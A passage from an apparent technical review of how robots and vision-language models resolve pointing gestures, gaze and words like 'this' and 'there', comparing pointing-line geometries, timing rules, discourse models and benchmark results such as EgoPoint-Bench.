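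Many robots use a soft version of the cone that gives each object a score of exp(−*θ*²/(2*σ*²)), where *θ* is the angle between the pointing line and the direction to the object, and *σ* is the spread of the cone. Suppose the only candidates are two white cups, and the line misses one by 4 degrees and the other by 7. With a spread of 10 degrees, the scores normalize to probabilities of 0.54 and 0.46, so the robot can detect that the gesture is ambiguous. With a spread of 3 degrees, the probabilities become 0.86 and 0.14. If the true pointing error is closer to 10 degrees, a robot using the 3-degree spread will confidently pick up the wrong cup quite often.

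For "there", the robot needs the area where the cone meets the table, which is longer than it is wide. Suppose a person with eyes at 160 cm points at a spot 1.5 metres away on a 75 cm table, and the eye-finger line may be off by 3 degrees in any direction. The spot could be 9 cm to either side, 17 cm nearer or 20 cm further away. A robot that has to put a cup down between two other things should therefore be less sure of the depth than of the sideways position.

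The choice between a ray and a cone also bears on a debate in the philosophy of language. On the traditional view, the pointing gesture directly supplies the referent of a word like "this", and the word's own meaning does not determine it. Lücking, Pfeiffer and Rieser (2015), in *Pointing and reference reconsidered*, tested this idea with games in which one person pointed at objects for another to identify, while motion trackers recorded the gestures. The idea failed most clearly for distant objects. Lücking and colleagues argue that the listener has to infer the referent by a default rule. Poesio and Rieser describe this as a two-step process in which the gesture marks out a region and the listener applies the rule to that region to get the object.

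This account fits the evidence from robots and from onlookers. Up close, the region may contain only one object, so it makes little difference whether the gesture picks out the object or the region. At two metres, a system that takes the gesture to pick out one object discards the other candidates before it can use the rest of the sentence to choose between them.

It is less clear that people have a cone in mind when they point. If they did, the participants who walked towards the map should have stopped as soon as only one city was inside the cone. Herbort and Krause found that participants did adjust their distance to the spacing of the cities, as the idea predicts, but went much closer than a cone would require. The cone is best seen as a description of how uncertain a gesture is, not of how people decide when to point.

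### Which line a robot should use

The experiments on people favour the line from the eye through the fingertip, but He, Tellex and Liu (2026) got a different result in *LEGS-POMDP*. Their system, which they ran on a four-legged robot, searches for objects that a person has described and pointed at. To choose a pointing line, they used YouRefIt, a collection of images of people pointing at objects. Software located the person's joints in 92.6% of cases. They then drew lines from several body parts through the wrist and compared each with the direction to the real target.

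| Line or cone | Average angular error | Images in which it covered the target |
|---|---|---|
| Eye to wrist | 24.4° | 72% |
| Nose to wrist | 23.2° | 75% |
| Elbow to wrist | 20.2° | 77% |
| Shoulder to wrist | 17.0° | 87% |
| Combined cone | 14.4° | 89% |

The combined cone starts at the wrist and follows the average of the eye, shoulder and elbow lines. Its opening angle depends on how far apart these three lines spread. Each single line had a fixed 15-degree cone, and a target counted as covered if the cone overlapped more than a quarter of the box around the target. The combined cone could grow wider, which makes covering a target easier, so its lower angular error is better evidence for it than its coverage.

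The Touch-Line Transformer is a neural network built around the line from the eye through the fingertip, which its designers call the "virtual touch line". *AD-DINO* (2024), which presents another model for finding the object a person is pointing at, reports that using this line made the Touch-Line Transformer better at finding the right object. However, a different group of researchers found the eye line to be the worst of the four single lines.

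The Touch-Line Transformer uses the fingertip, whereas He and colleagues used the wrist, because software often loses track of the fingers when the hand moves or something hides it. If the arm is straight, the choice hardly changes the shoulder line, since the shoulder, wrist and fingertip are all on it. But it changes the eye line, because people line up the fingertip, not the wrist, with the target, and the wrist is usually lower.

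In the three-metre example with the target at shoulder height, suppose the wrist is 18 cm closer to the body than the fingertip. The line from the eye through the fingertip hits the target exactly, but the line from the eye through the wrist passes 43 cm below it. Using the wrist removes the eye line's main advantage, but it can't explain the whole result, because the shoulder line still passes 80 cm above the target. Measured from the wrist, as in the table, the eye line's error would be about 9 degrees and the shoulder line's about 17. The shoulder figure happens to match the table, but the measured error for the eye line is more than twice the predicted 9 degrees.

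In the same calculation, the eye-wrist line passes below the target and the shoulder-wrist line passes above it. The combined cone probably does well because these errors partly cancel when the robot averages the two lines.

Another possible reason is that the images are flat. A straight line in the room is still straight in a photograph, so a target on the eye-finger line stays on it in the picture. But when someone points towards the camera, the eye and the wrist may be only a few pixels apart, and a small mistake in locating either one can change the line's direction a lot. He and colleagues noticed that when people faced the camera, the lines from the head sometimes differed in direction from the lines along the arm.

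An earlier study that included some of the same researchers avoided this problem by using a depth camera, which measures how far away each point is. In *Find it like a dog* (Pelgrim, He and colleagues, 2024), six dog owners pointed out which of four cups on the floor hid a treat. The researchers compared lines from the body with the cups' real positions in the room. The eye-wrist line scored 96.9% on a weighted measure of accuracy and the shoulder-wrist line 94.0%, which is too close to call with 72 trials from six people. The direction of the face alone scored only 51.8%. (The dogs went to the right cup first on 37% of trials.)

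So in three dimensions the eye line was no longer worse, even though Pelgrim and colleagues also used the wrist. But the cups must have been far enough apart to make the choice easy, because the eye-wrist line missed the right cup by 52 cm on average and still picked it out nearly every time. A miss that large would make the line almost useless for choosing between two touching white cups on a table.

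The people in the images may also have pointed differently because they were posing for a camera. Herbort and Kunde cite an experiment in which people pointed while watching themselves in a mirror. They tended to line up the arm, rather than the fingertip, with the target because that looked right from the outside. People posing for a picture might do the same, which would make the shoulder line more accurate. Nobody seems to have tested this on the YouRefIt images, so it remains a guess.

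Even the eye-fingertip line works better in some poses than others. *AD-DINO* argues that when people point at something close, they bend the arm to fit the space, so neither the eye line nor the arm line works well. He et al. also found that the best line varied. The elbow-wrist line was often most accurate for low targets but overshot high ones.

The eye line also has practical difficulties. In the three-metre example, a 2 cm error in the fingertip's position moves the line by 10 cm at the target. The line also has to start from the correct eye. In an informal test with seven people, including themselves, Bangerter and Oppenheimer found that pointers line up the finger with their dominant eye. If the robot starts the line midway between the eyes, about 3 cm from the dominant eye, the line will be 12 cm off to one side at three metres, which is enough for the robot to pick the wrong white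 cup.

On this evidence, a robot with a depth camera and a clear view of the hand should start from the eye-fingertip line when a person points at something distant with a straight arm. If the robot can only find the wrist, or only has a flat image, averaging several lines is safer. In either case, designers should measure the spread of the cone with the robot's own camera and users, since published errors range from about 2 degrees to more than 20 depending on the method.

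The alternative is to have a neural network learn the relationship between body and target from examples. *Pointing3D* (Arslanoglu, Yilmaz and colleagues, 2025) provides more than 65,000 video frames for this purpose. Given an image of a person pointing and a three-dimensional scan of the surroundings, the network has to mark the object the person means. Such a network could learn to handle bent arms and open hands without anyone writing a rule for them. But the people who pointed have to supply the correct answers in its training data. If onlookers supply them by judging from the pictures, the network will learn to place the target too high as well.

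## Gaze, timing and earlier talk

Only about 55% of the references in Deichler's virtual rooms came with a detectable pointing gesture. For the rest, a robot has to rely on where the speaker looks, when they look there, and what the two people have already said.

### When the speaker does not point

Deichler's system, PoseRefer, gives each object in the room two scores. One measures how closely the speaker's arms, head and torso line up with the object. The other measures how well the words fit the object's category, such as "vase" or "chair". The system adds the two scores using weights learned from training data. Its top-1 accuracy depended heavily on whether the speaker pointed:

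| Evidence | With pointing | Without clear pointing |
|---|---|---|
| Body only | 27.9% | 7.7% |
| Words only | 23.2% | 27.2% |
| Both | 36.6% | 26.1% |

(The last row is a weighted average of Deichler's results for finer grades of gesture.)

When speakers didn't point, the direction of their head and torso still beat random guessing, which would score about 2%. But combining body direction with the words gave slightly worse results than using the words alone. The system gave the body about a quarter of the weight and the words three quarters for every reference, which suited neither references with pointing nor those without. Deichler suggests reducing the body's weight when the speaker isn't pointing.

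The learned weights are a poor guide to how much gesture matters to people. When Deichler removed the object categories from a similar version of the system, the weight on the body rose from 22% to 84%. Without categories, the words gave every object the same score, so only the body distinguished them.

Even a clear gesture may not single out one object. *Toward Open-World Human-Robot Interaction* (Higger, Rygina and colleagues, 2023) classified 1,067 gestures people made while teaching each other to build with blocks. Only 36.6% picked out a single block. Another 40.6% indicated a small region, and 9.7% were vague points, such as a wave towards something out of sight. The people classifying the gestures agreed only moderately well, so these percentages are rough.

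### Where people look as they speak

People usually look at an object before they mention it. *Eye'll Help You Out!* cites experiments in which speakers looked at the object 0.8 to 1 second before referring to it, and listeners looked at it 0.2 to 0.3 seconds after the reference began. In *Look together*, instructors took longer, naming the object an average of 1.31 seconds after first looking at it, perhaps because they sometimes had to search for it.

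A robot that checks where a speaker is looking when they say "that" may check too late. Someone can say "put that there" in about a second, and by the time they say "that", they may already be looking at the tray where they want the object put.

People also look at many things they don't mean, as they search the table, check the listener's face or plan their next step. *I Can See Your Aim* (2018) describes "look-ahead fixations", which are glances at objects a person is about to use. *Exploring Temporal Dependencies in Multimodal Referring Expressions with Mixed Reality* (Sibirtseva, Ghadirzadeh and colleagues, 2019) reports that people in the team's previous study often looked at each other more than at the target. While describing one object, some spent more time looking at the next. Choosing the object the speaker looked at longest can therefore give the wrong answer too.

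### How far to trust each cue

Gross, Krenn and Scheutz (2017), in *The Reliability of Non-verbal Cues for Situated Reference Resolution*, measured how often each cue led to the right object. They went back to Gross's recordings of the tube task and analysed 207 references:

| Cue | References with this cue | How often it indicated the right object |
|---|---|---|
| Words that identify the object | 48 | 100% |
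| Gesture | 37 | 76% |
| Gaze | 207 | about 40% |

"Gesture" here includes pointing at an object, holding it up and hovering a hand over it. Gaze was right much less often than gesture, but it was always available, which is why it could account for more references than pointing did in Gross's earlier analysis.

Gross and colleagues found no pattern that showed when gaze would be right, and concluded that it was too unreliable for automatic reference resolution. That conclusion is fair for a robot that relies on gaze alone, but a weak cue can still help to choose between two candidates. The teachers referred to nine objects or parts. Suppose they look at the one they mean 40% of the time and divide their remaining looks evenly among the other eight, at 7.5% each. If a robot considers two objects equally likely and sees the speaker look at one of them, the probability it assigns to that one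 should rise from 0.5 to 0.4/(0.4 + 0.075) = 0.84.

Stray looks are not spread evenly. Suppose that 30% of the time, the speaker looks at the object they will need next. If one of the two candidates might be that object, a look at it raises the robot's belief that the speaker means it to only 0.4/(0.4 + 0.3) = 0.57. Gaze is therefore least useful in tasks with several steps, where the speaker could plausibly mean the next object.

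The teachers' hands often gave better evidence than their eyes. When a phrase such as "the tube" fitted several things, knowing which object the teacher had last grasped and was still holding resolved 28 of 55 references. For "here" and "there", the best cue was where the held object was heading, which mattered in 41 of 43 cases. Only five of the 43 came with a gesture, and two of those gestures were directed somewhere else.

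These cues exist because the teachers did the task themselves. Someone who tells a robot to "put that there" usually isn't holding the object, so the robot has to rely on gaze, pointing and earlier talk. The speaker's hands are also free, so they may point more often than the teachers did.

### What head direction can stand in for

A camera across the room often can't see the speaker's pupils clearly, so many systems use head direction instead. *SemanticScanpath* (Menendez, Gienger and colleagues, 2025) counted an object as looked at if it stayed within 8 degrees of the head's direction for at least a tenth of a second. Eight degrees is 14 cm at one metre and 28 cm at two metres. This margin can separate a bottle from a bowl at the other end of the table, but not two white cups that almost touch. With only five objects on the table, 20% of the looks matched more than one.

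One system described each of the speaker's looks in text, giving the objects looked at and the duration, and passed this to a large language model along with the spoken request. Seven people made three requests in each of two scenes. For "could you use this glass?", the model chose the right glass 18.1% of the time from the words and a list of objects, and 100% of the time when it also had the gaze descriptions. For "could you pass me that bottle?", adding gaze raised accuracy from 77.6% to 100%. Accuracy without gaze was higher for the bottle because the speaker had just mentioned cereal, which made milk more likely than orange juice.

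Gaze helped less when the speaker asked for sugar, which was in a small bowl and not visible to the robot. Adding gaze raised accuracy from 0% to 56.3%. The model had to work out that the speaker was looking at the bowl rather than the sugar itself.

The two perfect scores overstate how well head direction would work in a kitchen. Participants practised looking at objects as if pointing with their noses, and repeated a request if the system hadn't registered a look at the target. Many of the test conversations also recombined the same seven people's requests.

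People may make their head movements easier to read when they talk to a robot. Sibirtseva and colleagues report that people gestured more with human partners and relied more on speech and exaggerated head movements with robots. The headset in their study estimated where on a table each person was looking to within about 5 cm, after that person had looked at 14 known points. A household robot could ask its regular users, but not visitors, to do something similar.

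### Matching two words to two gestures

"Put that there" contains two deictic words and is often accompanied by two gestures. Even if the robot interprets both gestures correctly, it still has to decide which gesture belongs to which word.

Suppose the speaker begins the sentence at time 0, says "that" at 0.3 seconds and "there" at 0.7 seconds. The hand points at a white cup from half a second before the sentence until 0.2 seconds into it. It then swings across the table and points at the tray from 0.9 seconds onwards. Simple matching rules give different results:

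| Rule | "that" | "there" |
|---|---|---|
| Hand's direction at the start of the word | just past the white cup | somewhere between cup and tray |
| Last gesture begun before the word | white cup | white cup |
| Next gesture begun after the word | tray | tray |
| Gesture closest in time | white cup | tray |
| One gesture per word, in order | white cup | tray |

Bolt's system used the direction the hand was pointing when the user said "that" or "there", which worked because users could see the cursor. With the "next gesture" rule, the robot would pick up the tray.

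The "closest in time" rule works here, but only by a small margin. If the speech recogniser places "there" 0.25 seconds too early, the gesture at the cup becomes the closest to both words. Matching gestures to words in order still works despite this mistake, but fails if the speaker makes only one gesture. After "the blue cup is dirty", the speaker may point only at the tray, because "that" already refers to the cup. A robot that matches the first gesture to the first word would again pick up the tray.

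*Listening with the Eyes* (Zhou, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of matching with 811 short videos in English and Chinese. In each, a person points silently or while giving a command such as "take this" or "put this here". For each thing or place the person means, a model has to choose the right description from a list of six to eight, mark the right spot in the last frame, and give a time at which the person was pointing to it. People got all three right 96.9% of the time, while Gemini-3-Pro, the best model with ordinary video and sound, did so 17.0% of the time.

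Gemini-3-Pro scored 29.2% on commands with one referent but 10.6% per referent on commands with two. It got both referents right in 1.8% of the two-referent videos. If it had resolved each referent as often as in the one-referent videos, and errors were independent, it would have got both right in about 8.5%. So a second referent makes each one harder to resolve, as well as giving the model another chance to make a mistake.

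Zhou and colleagues blame the matching of words to gestures. This is probably only part of the explanation, because many of the two-referent commands ended with a place, such as "here", and places may be harder to identify than objects. The scores also understate how well the models would do on a robot, which needs to identify the object and the spot but doesn't have to report when the gesture happened. Gemini-3-Pro chose the right description 63.9% of the time.

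Changing the models' input gives better evidence of a matching problem. Zhou and colleagues replaced the video with timestamped still frames, and the sound with a checked transcript that gave the start and end time of each word. Gemini-3-Pro's score rose from 17.0% to 42.9%, and the smaller Gemini-3-Flash's score rose from 7.0% to 48.1%.

The researchers then removed only the word times. The share of gestures that Gemini-3-Pro timed correctly fell from 86.9% to 76.6% on commands with one referent, and from 68.4% to 40.0% on commands with three or four. Word times mattered most when there were several gestures to choose from, as we would expect if the task is to match words with gestures. But Gemini-3-Flash's share fell much less, so models differ in how much they depend on word times.

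### Choosing the time window

Most systems look for a gesture or glance within a set time window around the word. If the window is too narrow, the system misses the right gesture, and if it is too wide, the system also picks up the gesture for the neighbouring word.

People can finish a gesture a second or more before they say the word that goes with it. For *Integration and Synchronization of Input Modes during Multimodal Human-Computer Interaction* (1997), Oviatt, DeAngeli and Kuhn recorded 18 people giving commands to a map by speaking and drawing with a pen. When a command contained a word like "here" or "this", people finished the matching pen mark before saying the word 43% of the time. The gap between the mark and the word averaged 1.1 seconds and was nearly always under three. A system that matched each word only to marks made within half a second of it would miss most of these.

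A pen mark stays on the screen, though, so the speaker can take their time. A pointing hand has to stay up until the listener has understood, so the gaps between gesture and word are probably shorter. In a quick "put that there", a window that reaches 1.1 seconds back from "there" would also include the earlier gesture at the cup.

For the arms, Deichler used a time window covering a third of a second on either side of the moment when the hand held still. For the head and torso, the window ran from half a second before the phrase to half a second after it. Since people often look at an object 0.8 to 1 second before mentioning it, this second window may miss short early looks. Deichler also took the moment when the hand held still from the dataset, whereas a real robot would have to detect it.

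A system can learn the timing instead of using a fixed window. Sibirtseva and colleagues recorded 30 people asking a robot for Lego blocks while a hidden person interpreted the requests. Several blocks shared a colour and shape, so words alone often didn't identify the right one. The program estimated how likely each block was to be the one requested, and updated the estimates with each word, head movement and gesture. One version also learned the typical gap between a word and the accompanying look or gesture, so it could give less weight to looks and gestures that were badly timed.

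The learned timing raised the accuracy of the first guess from 55.8% to 68.5% and cut the average time to a decision from 25 seconds to 15. When the program kept adjusting the timing to each person, accuracy rose to 76.6%. This fits the finding in *Where is "it"?* (Kaur, Tremaine and colleagues, 2003) that the timing of gaze and speech differs significantly between people but is regular enough to model for each user.

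Each request in the Lego study had only one target, so the program never had to match a gesture to one of two words. The requests for a glass or a bottle in Menendez and colleagues' study also had one target each, and accuracy on them stayed above 98% when the researchers shuffled the order of the looks. The order would matter much more for "put that there", because it helps to show which thing to move and where to put it.

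### What earlier talk allows "it" and "that" to mean

The preceding conversation also limits what a word like "it" or "that" can mean. If someone says "the blue cup is dirty" and then "put it in the sink", "it" almost certainly means the blue cup, even if the speaker is looking at the sink.

Gundel, Hedberg and Zacharski (1993), in *Cognitive Status and the Form of Referring Expressions in Discourse*, describe such limits with a ranking called the givenness hierarchy. It links each form of words to the attention or knowledge that the speaker assumes the listener already has:

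| Status of the referent | Meaning | Typical form |
|---|---|---|
| In focus | the current centre of attention | it |
| Activated | in the listener's mind right now | this, that, this cup |
| Familiar | already known to the listener | that cup |
| Uniquely identifiable | the listener can identify it from the phrase | the cup |
| Referential | the speaker has a particular one in mind | this cup, as in "I saw this cup in a shop" |
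| Type identifiable | the listener knows what kind of thing it is | a cup |

Each status includes all those below it, so something in focus is also activated, familiar and so on. Each referring form sets a minimum status for its referent. "It" requires a referent in focus, while "that cup" can refer to any cup that is at least familiar.

As Gross and colleagues explain, a later set of rules for applying the hierarchy treats anything the speaker looks at or gestures towards as activated. Pointing at a white cup therefore makes the cup a candidate for "that", but isn't enough by itself to make it a candidate for "it".

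The blue cup is also a candidate for "that", since anything in focus is also activated. To choose between the two, Gundel and colleagues add the philosopher Paul Grice's principle that speakers give as much information as the listener needs. A speaker who meant the blue cup could have used the more specific "it", so "that" suggests the speaker meant something else. This evidence is weak, and if the speaker doesn't point, the blue cup is still the best guess.

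Williams, Acharya and colleagues (2016) turned the hierarchy into a method for robots. The robot groups candidates by status, and the speaker's wording determines which groups it searches. Pal, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Givenness Hierarchy Theoretic Cognitive Status Filtering*, call this method the first implementation of the full hierarchy. They worked on the opposite problem of how a robot should choose between saying "it" and "the cup", which requires estimating the object's status. They compared fixed rules for estimating it with a "cognitive status filter", which assigns probabilities to the possible statuses.

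Those probabilities could also help a robot understand people. Suppose the blue cup has an 80% chance of being in focus and a white cup has a 10% chance. If both cups were equally likely to be the one the speaker meant before the speaker said "it", the blue cup is now eight times as likely as the white one.

Earlier talk can also mention things the robot has never seen. Higger and colleagues give the example of a nurse who tells a robot to find a glass of water in the kitchen and "bring it to the patient". The robot has to create an entry for a glass that isn't in any camera image yet. Williams and colleagues' method can do this, but a system that can only draw a box on the current image has to box something else.

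The hierarchy works only if the robot has understood the earlier talk. In the tube recordings, seven of 35 pronouns referred back to a phrase that identified the object by itself. Another 11 referred back to a phrase that was itself unclear without a view of the scene. A robot that misunderstands "the marker" will also misunderstand the "it" that follows. Most of the remaining pronouns referred to something in the teacher's hands.

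### Rewriting a vague phrase before looking for it

In *MM-Conv*, Deichler, O'Regan and colleagues (2026) measured how much earlier talk helps people and models. Their dataset, which PoseRefer also used, contains 6.7 hours of conversation in virtual reality. In it, one person showed another around simulated apartments, for example while playing someone bragging about a new home. Motion sensors and a headset recorded the main speaker's body, hands and gaze.

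Pronouns, which here include "that" and "that one" as well as "it", made up 49.3% of the main speakers' 4,211 references and 69.2% of their partners' 1,547. The partners were told not to bring up new objects, so they mostly talked about things already under discussion.

The researchers showed 78 people still images from the main speaker's viewpoint, along with the words, and asked them to click on the object the words referred to. Some people also saw earlier talk, usually the previous five utterances on the same topic. Five VLMs had to draw a box around the object instead. Qwen2.5-VL did best overall among the models.

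The researchers then tried splitting the task in two. Qwen2.5-VL first read the conversation without any images and replaced the vague phrase with a clear one, replacing "it" with "the wall painting", for example. A separate model then looked in the image for what the new phrase described. GroundingDINO, an object detector that can't follow a conversation, was the best at this second step.

| | Full noun phrases | Partial descriptions | Pronouns |
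|---|---|---|---|
| People, without earlier talk | 73.2% | 47.9% | 37.4% |
| People, with earlier talk | 62.5% | 61.0% | 55.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, without earlier talk | 51.8% | 22.5% | 5.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, with earlier talk | 53.2% | 29.6% | 30.4% |
| Rewriting, then Qwen2.5-VL | 54.4% | 40.8% | 50.3% |
| Rewriting, then GroundingDINO | 61.1% | 49.5% | 56.7% |

Earlier talk helped people a lot with pronouns and partial descriptions, such as "the yellowish one", but made them worse at full noun phrases, perhaps because the extra text was distracting. A robot may do better to consult the conversation only when the phrase is vague.

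Rewriting nearly doubled the best score on pronouns, from 30.4% to 56.7%, but part of that gain comes from switching to GroundingDINO. When Qwen2.5-VL did both steps, its accuracy rose by 20 percentage points, which is a fairer measure of what rewriting adds. Qwen2.5-VL had the same conversation before rewriting was added, so interpreting the talk and searching the image at the same time must have lowered its accuracy. Newer models may gain less from separating the two steps.

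GroundingDINO's 56.7% doesn't show that it beat people at pronouns. People only had to click inside the box around the object, while the models' boxes had to overlap the correct one by at least half. People also saw a still image, without the movement and timing that the original listener had.

The rewriting step kept the right referent in 83.4% of the cases the researchers checked. The search succeeded 55.0% of the time after a good rewrite and 23.4% of the time after a bad one. A wrong rewrite may also be harder to notice later, because "the wall painting" sounds more certain than "it".

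Rewriting also can't help when a speaker points at something new and says "that", since nothing in the conversation identifies it. Deichler's PoseRefer uses the speaker's body but only the current utterance, and it reached 23.3% on pronouns. The two scores aren't comparable, because PoseRefer chose from every object in the room and the other models searched an image. A robot needs evidence from both the speaker's body and earlier talk, but neither study combined them. The rewriting tests also left out "there" and vague phrases like "the area", so they don't show whether earlier talk would help a robot find the spot beside the tray.

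## How vision-language models misread a pointing hand

A robot built from separate parts can compute a pointing line and look for objects along it. A VLM can be one of those parts, but people increasingly use it alone, showing it a picture of a pointing hand and asking "what is this?". A VLM can answer without following the finger, and tests show that it often does.

### From picture to answer

Suppose someone wearing smart glasses points at one of two white cups and asks what it is. A typical VLM works as follows:

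1. A visual encoder divides the camera image into small squares and turns each into a list of numbers that describes its contents.
2. The model places these lists in a sequence with the words of the question.
3. A language model processes the sequence. The word "this" can pick up information from any part of the image, such as the finger, the cup or the kettle behind it.
4. The model produces its answer piece by piece. If the task is to locate the cup, the pieces are the coordinates of a box.

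Training makes correct answers more likely, however the model arrives at them. When a photo shows a finger pointing at a cup, a model can correctly answer "a cup" by following the direction of the finger, but also by picking the object nearest the finger or the largest thing in view. If, for example, the nearest object is the right one in 80% of training pictures, a model that always picks it will be wrong in only 20% of them, and only those pictures will push it to learn which way the finger points.

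A second obstacle is that the image is flat, so a line drawn along the finger may cross a cup, a kettle and a window. Identifying which one the person means requires knowing how far away each object is and how steeply the finger tilts away from the camera.

Pictures from the pointing person's own viewpoint should be easier to interpret, but the wrong cup can look closer to the finger even when the person has aimed perfectly. The camera on a pair of glasses sits slightly to one side of the aiming eye, so it doesn't see the fingertip covering the target as the eye does. If the camera is 5 cm from the eye, the fingertip is 60 cm away and the target is 3 metres away, the fingertip will appear in front of a spot 5 × (300/60 − 1) = 20 cm from the target.

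### EgoPoint-Bench

*Do MLLMs Understand Pointing?* (Li, Gao and colleagues, July 2026) presents EgoPoint-Bench, the most detailed test of this ability. The benchmark has 11,729 questions about things a person is pointing at, all with first-person images.

Of these questions, 10,567 use simulated images. A program chose an object in a 3D model of a room, put a camera at eye height within about three metres of the object, and added a hand whose index finger pointed straight at it. The program discarded the image if anything blocked the line from finger to object. The other 1,162 use real images from eight volunteers, who wore smart glasses in places such as supermarkets, furniture shops and zoos. The volunteers named each target aloud, so the correct answer didn't depend on an onlooker's guess.

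The questions ask what an object is, what it is for, where it is or what is written on it. Some contain a false assumption, such as "Is this object a bicycle?" when the person is pointing at a traffic cone. Most are multiple-choice or true/false. The rest are open-ended, and another AI model, GPT-4o, grades the answers.

People correctly answered 95.9% of a sample of 1,000 questions. The best model without extra training, Gemini 3 Flash, scored 62.7% on the test set of 1,929 simulated and 1,162 real images. Gemini 3 Pro scored 62.3%, Qwen3-VL-32B 60.5% and GPT-5.2 Instant 59.3%. Random guessing on the multiple-choice and true/false questions would score about 30%. These models date from 2025, so newer ones may do better.

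The scores measure correct answers, and a model can answer correctly even when it has chosen the wrong object. If someone points at one of two white cups and asks what colour it is, a model that chooses the wrong cup still answers correctly, but a robot that picks up the wrong cup has failed. The multiple-choice format also raises scores by giving the model a list of options, which a robot doesn't get. On questions about basic properties such as an object's type or colour, Gemini 3 Pro scored 60.4% with options and 33.2% without.

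Models did better on real images than on simulated ones. Gemini 3 Pro scored 72.0% on the real images and 56.4% on the simulated ones, while people scored about 96% on both. One possible reason is that the volunteers filmed whatever caught their interest, while the simulated targets weren't chosen that way, so a model that picks the most eye-catching object would be right more often on the real images.

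### How the models go wrong

Li and colleagues examined 400 wrong answers from Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-VL-8B, half from simulated and half from real images, and sorted them into three types:

- **Proximal distraction.** The model picks something right next to the finger instead of following the finger's direction. In one example, a user pointed at a white jacket, but the finger appeared closer to a brown one in the image. Both models said the jacket was brown.
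- **Gesture neglect.** The model ignores the hand and picks something eye-catching or far away. This may be what happened when a user pointed at some clothes hangers and asked about the object's purpose, and a model answered that it provided a safe exit route.
- **Reasoning failure.** The model finds the right object but gives the wrong answer about it.

Proximal distraction and gesture neglect were the two most common of the three error types, so together they must account for at least two thirds of the errors. Most wrong answers therefore came from misresolving the reference, and knowing more about cups or jackets would not have prevented them.

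The classification depends on human judgement, because a short answer like "brown" doesn't show which object the model chose. The distinction still matters to robot designers. A robot that ignores the hand will make the same mistake wherever the person points, but one that picks the object nearest the finger will often be right when the person stands close to the target and wrong when they point across the room.

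### When "this" works better than "the object I am pointing at"

EgoPoint-Bench words its questions in three ways. Some mention the gesture ("the object I am pointing at"), some suggest a location ("that thing over there"), and some use only a word like "this" or "it". The first wording should be the easiest, since it tells the model to use the hand. The scores don't show this consistently:

| Model | Simulated, "the object I am pointing at" | Simulated, "this" | Real, "the object I am pointing at" | Real, "this" |
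|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 51.0% | 59.5% | 72.6% | 72.8% |
| GPT-5 mini | 58.2% | 56.0% | 59.3% | 64.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 50.5% | 62.3% | 64.3% | 64.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B after extra training | 83.8% | 81.2% | 69.6% | 75.8% |

Li and colleagues compared the explicit wording with "this" on simulated and real images, using five models without extra training. The models scored lower with the explicit wording in six of the ten comparisons, although the gap was under half a percentage point in two of those six. Li and colleagues conclude that the models only weakly connect a phrase about pointing with the hand in the image.

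That may be right, but each combination of scene and object appears only once in the simulated data, so the two wordings come with different objects, and one set may be harder. This is less likely for the simulated images, because extra training reversed Qwen3-VL-32B's gap on them. On real images, however, all three models the researchers retested after extra training scored 6 to 8 points lower with the explicit wording, so the real questions that mention pointing may be harder.

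There is no good evidence yet that telling an assistant "I'm pointing at it" makes it attend more to the hand. Asking about the same object in the same image with each wording would settle the question.

### Training on simulated hands

If models misread pointing because they have rarely seen it, more examples should help. Li and colleagues fine-tuned (further trained) eight open models on the simulated questions, then tested them on new simulated images and on the real ones. The table gives the scores of four of them before and after fine-tuning. The last column covers only questions about basic properties, which usually require the model to find the right object.

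| Model | Simulated images | Real images | Real images, basic properties |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 48.2% → 80.9% | 46.4% → 59.6% | 31.7% → 40.1% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 52.6% → 78.9% | 57.1% → 66.1% | 50.1% → 50.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 58.3% → 81.4% | 58.1% → 72.0% | 47.8% → 60.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 58.3% → 82.2% | 64.3% → 71.8% | 56.4% → 62.1% |

Fine-tuning raised all eight models' scores by 22 to 33 percentage points on simulated images but only 5 to 14 on real ones. The best fine-tuned model on real images, Qwen3-VL-8B, only matched Gemini 3 Pro, which had no extra training.

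Even these smaller gains probably overstate how much the models learned about pointing. On real-image questions with false assumptions, Qwen3-VL-8B rose from 53.2% to 88.6% and InternVL3.5-8B from 50.8% to 90.0%. A model can improve on such questions by learning to distrust them, without getting better at identifying what a finger is pointing at. On real-image questions about basic properties, the gains ranged from 0.5 to 12.6 points. The researchers put the margin of error for the whole real test set at about 3 points, so some of these gains may be due to chance.

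The fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-8B corrected between 57.0% and 72.4% of the failures in the error analysis, depending on the dataset. But the analysis included only cases that started out wrong, so changing an answer could not make the results worse. Random guessing among four options would have corrected about a quarter of the multiple-choice cases.

Li and colleagues attribute the smaller gain on real images to the greater variety of real pointing and backgrounds. The angle of the simulated finger may also contribute. The simulator points the finger straight from the hand to the object, but when people aim by eye, the finger may point in a slightly different direction. A model trained on the simulated images could learn to follow the finger accurately and still misidentify the object a real person means. Placing the simulated fingertip on the line from eye to target would test this.

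### EgoPoint-Ground

A robot usually has to locate an object, not answer questions about it. *Beyond Language* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduced EgoPoint-Ground, which tests this ability to locate objects more directly. (Despite the similar name, the benchmark comes from a different team.) The model gets a first-person image, a box marking the pointing hand, and a phrase such as "this object" or "that boy". It has to draw a box around the target, with the usual pass mark of 0.5 for overlap.

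The dataset has 15,338 images, of which 39% come from smart glasses and the rest are synthetic or AI-edited. Almost half of the targets are people. In 64% of the images, at least two objects belong to the same category, so a phrase like "that boy" often doesn't identify the target.

On the real images, Qwen3-VL-8B passed 70.1% of the time and people passed 91.8%. The images contain only 2.8 candidates on average, and the model doesn't have to find the hand, so its score can't be compared directly with the much lower results on EgoPoint-Bench.

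*Beyond Language* also tested what each clue contributed, using a mixture of real and synthetic images. Qwen3-VL-4B passed this often:

- 56.6% with neither the phrase nor the box around the hand
- 61.2% with only the box around the hand
- 68.4% with only the phrase
- 70.2% with both

Marking the hand added only 1.8 points once the model had the phrase. But the hand was visible in the image in every condition, so the small gain doesn't show that the gesture was nearly useless. People scored over 90% with only the phrase, presumably because they could see where the finger pointed. The model may have scored 56.6% because it was already using the visible hand, or because the target was often the most prominent thing in the picture.

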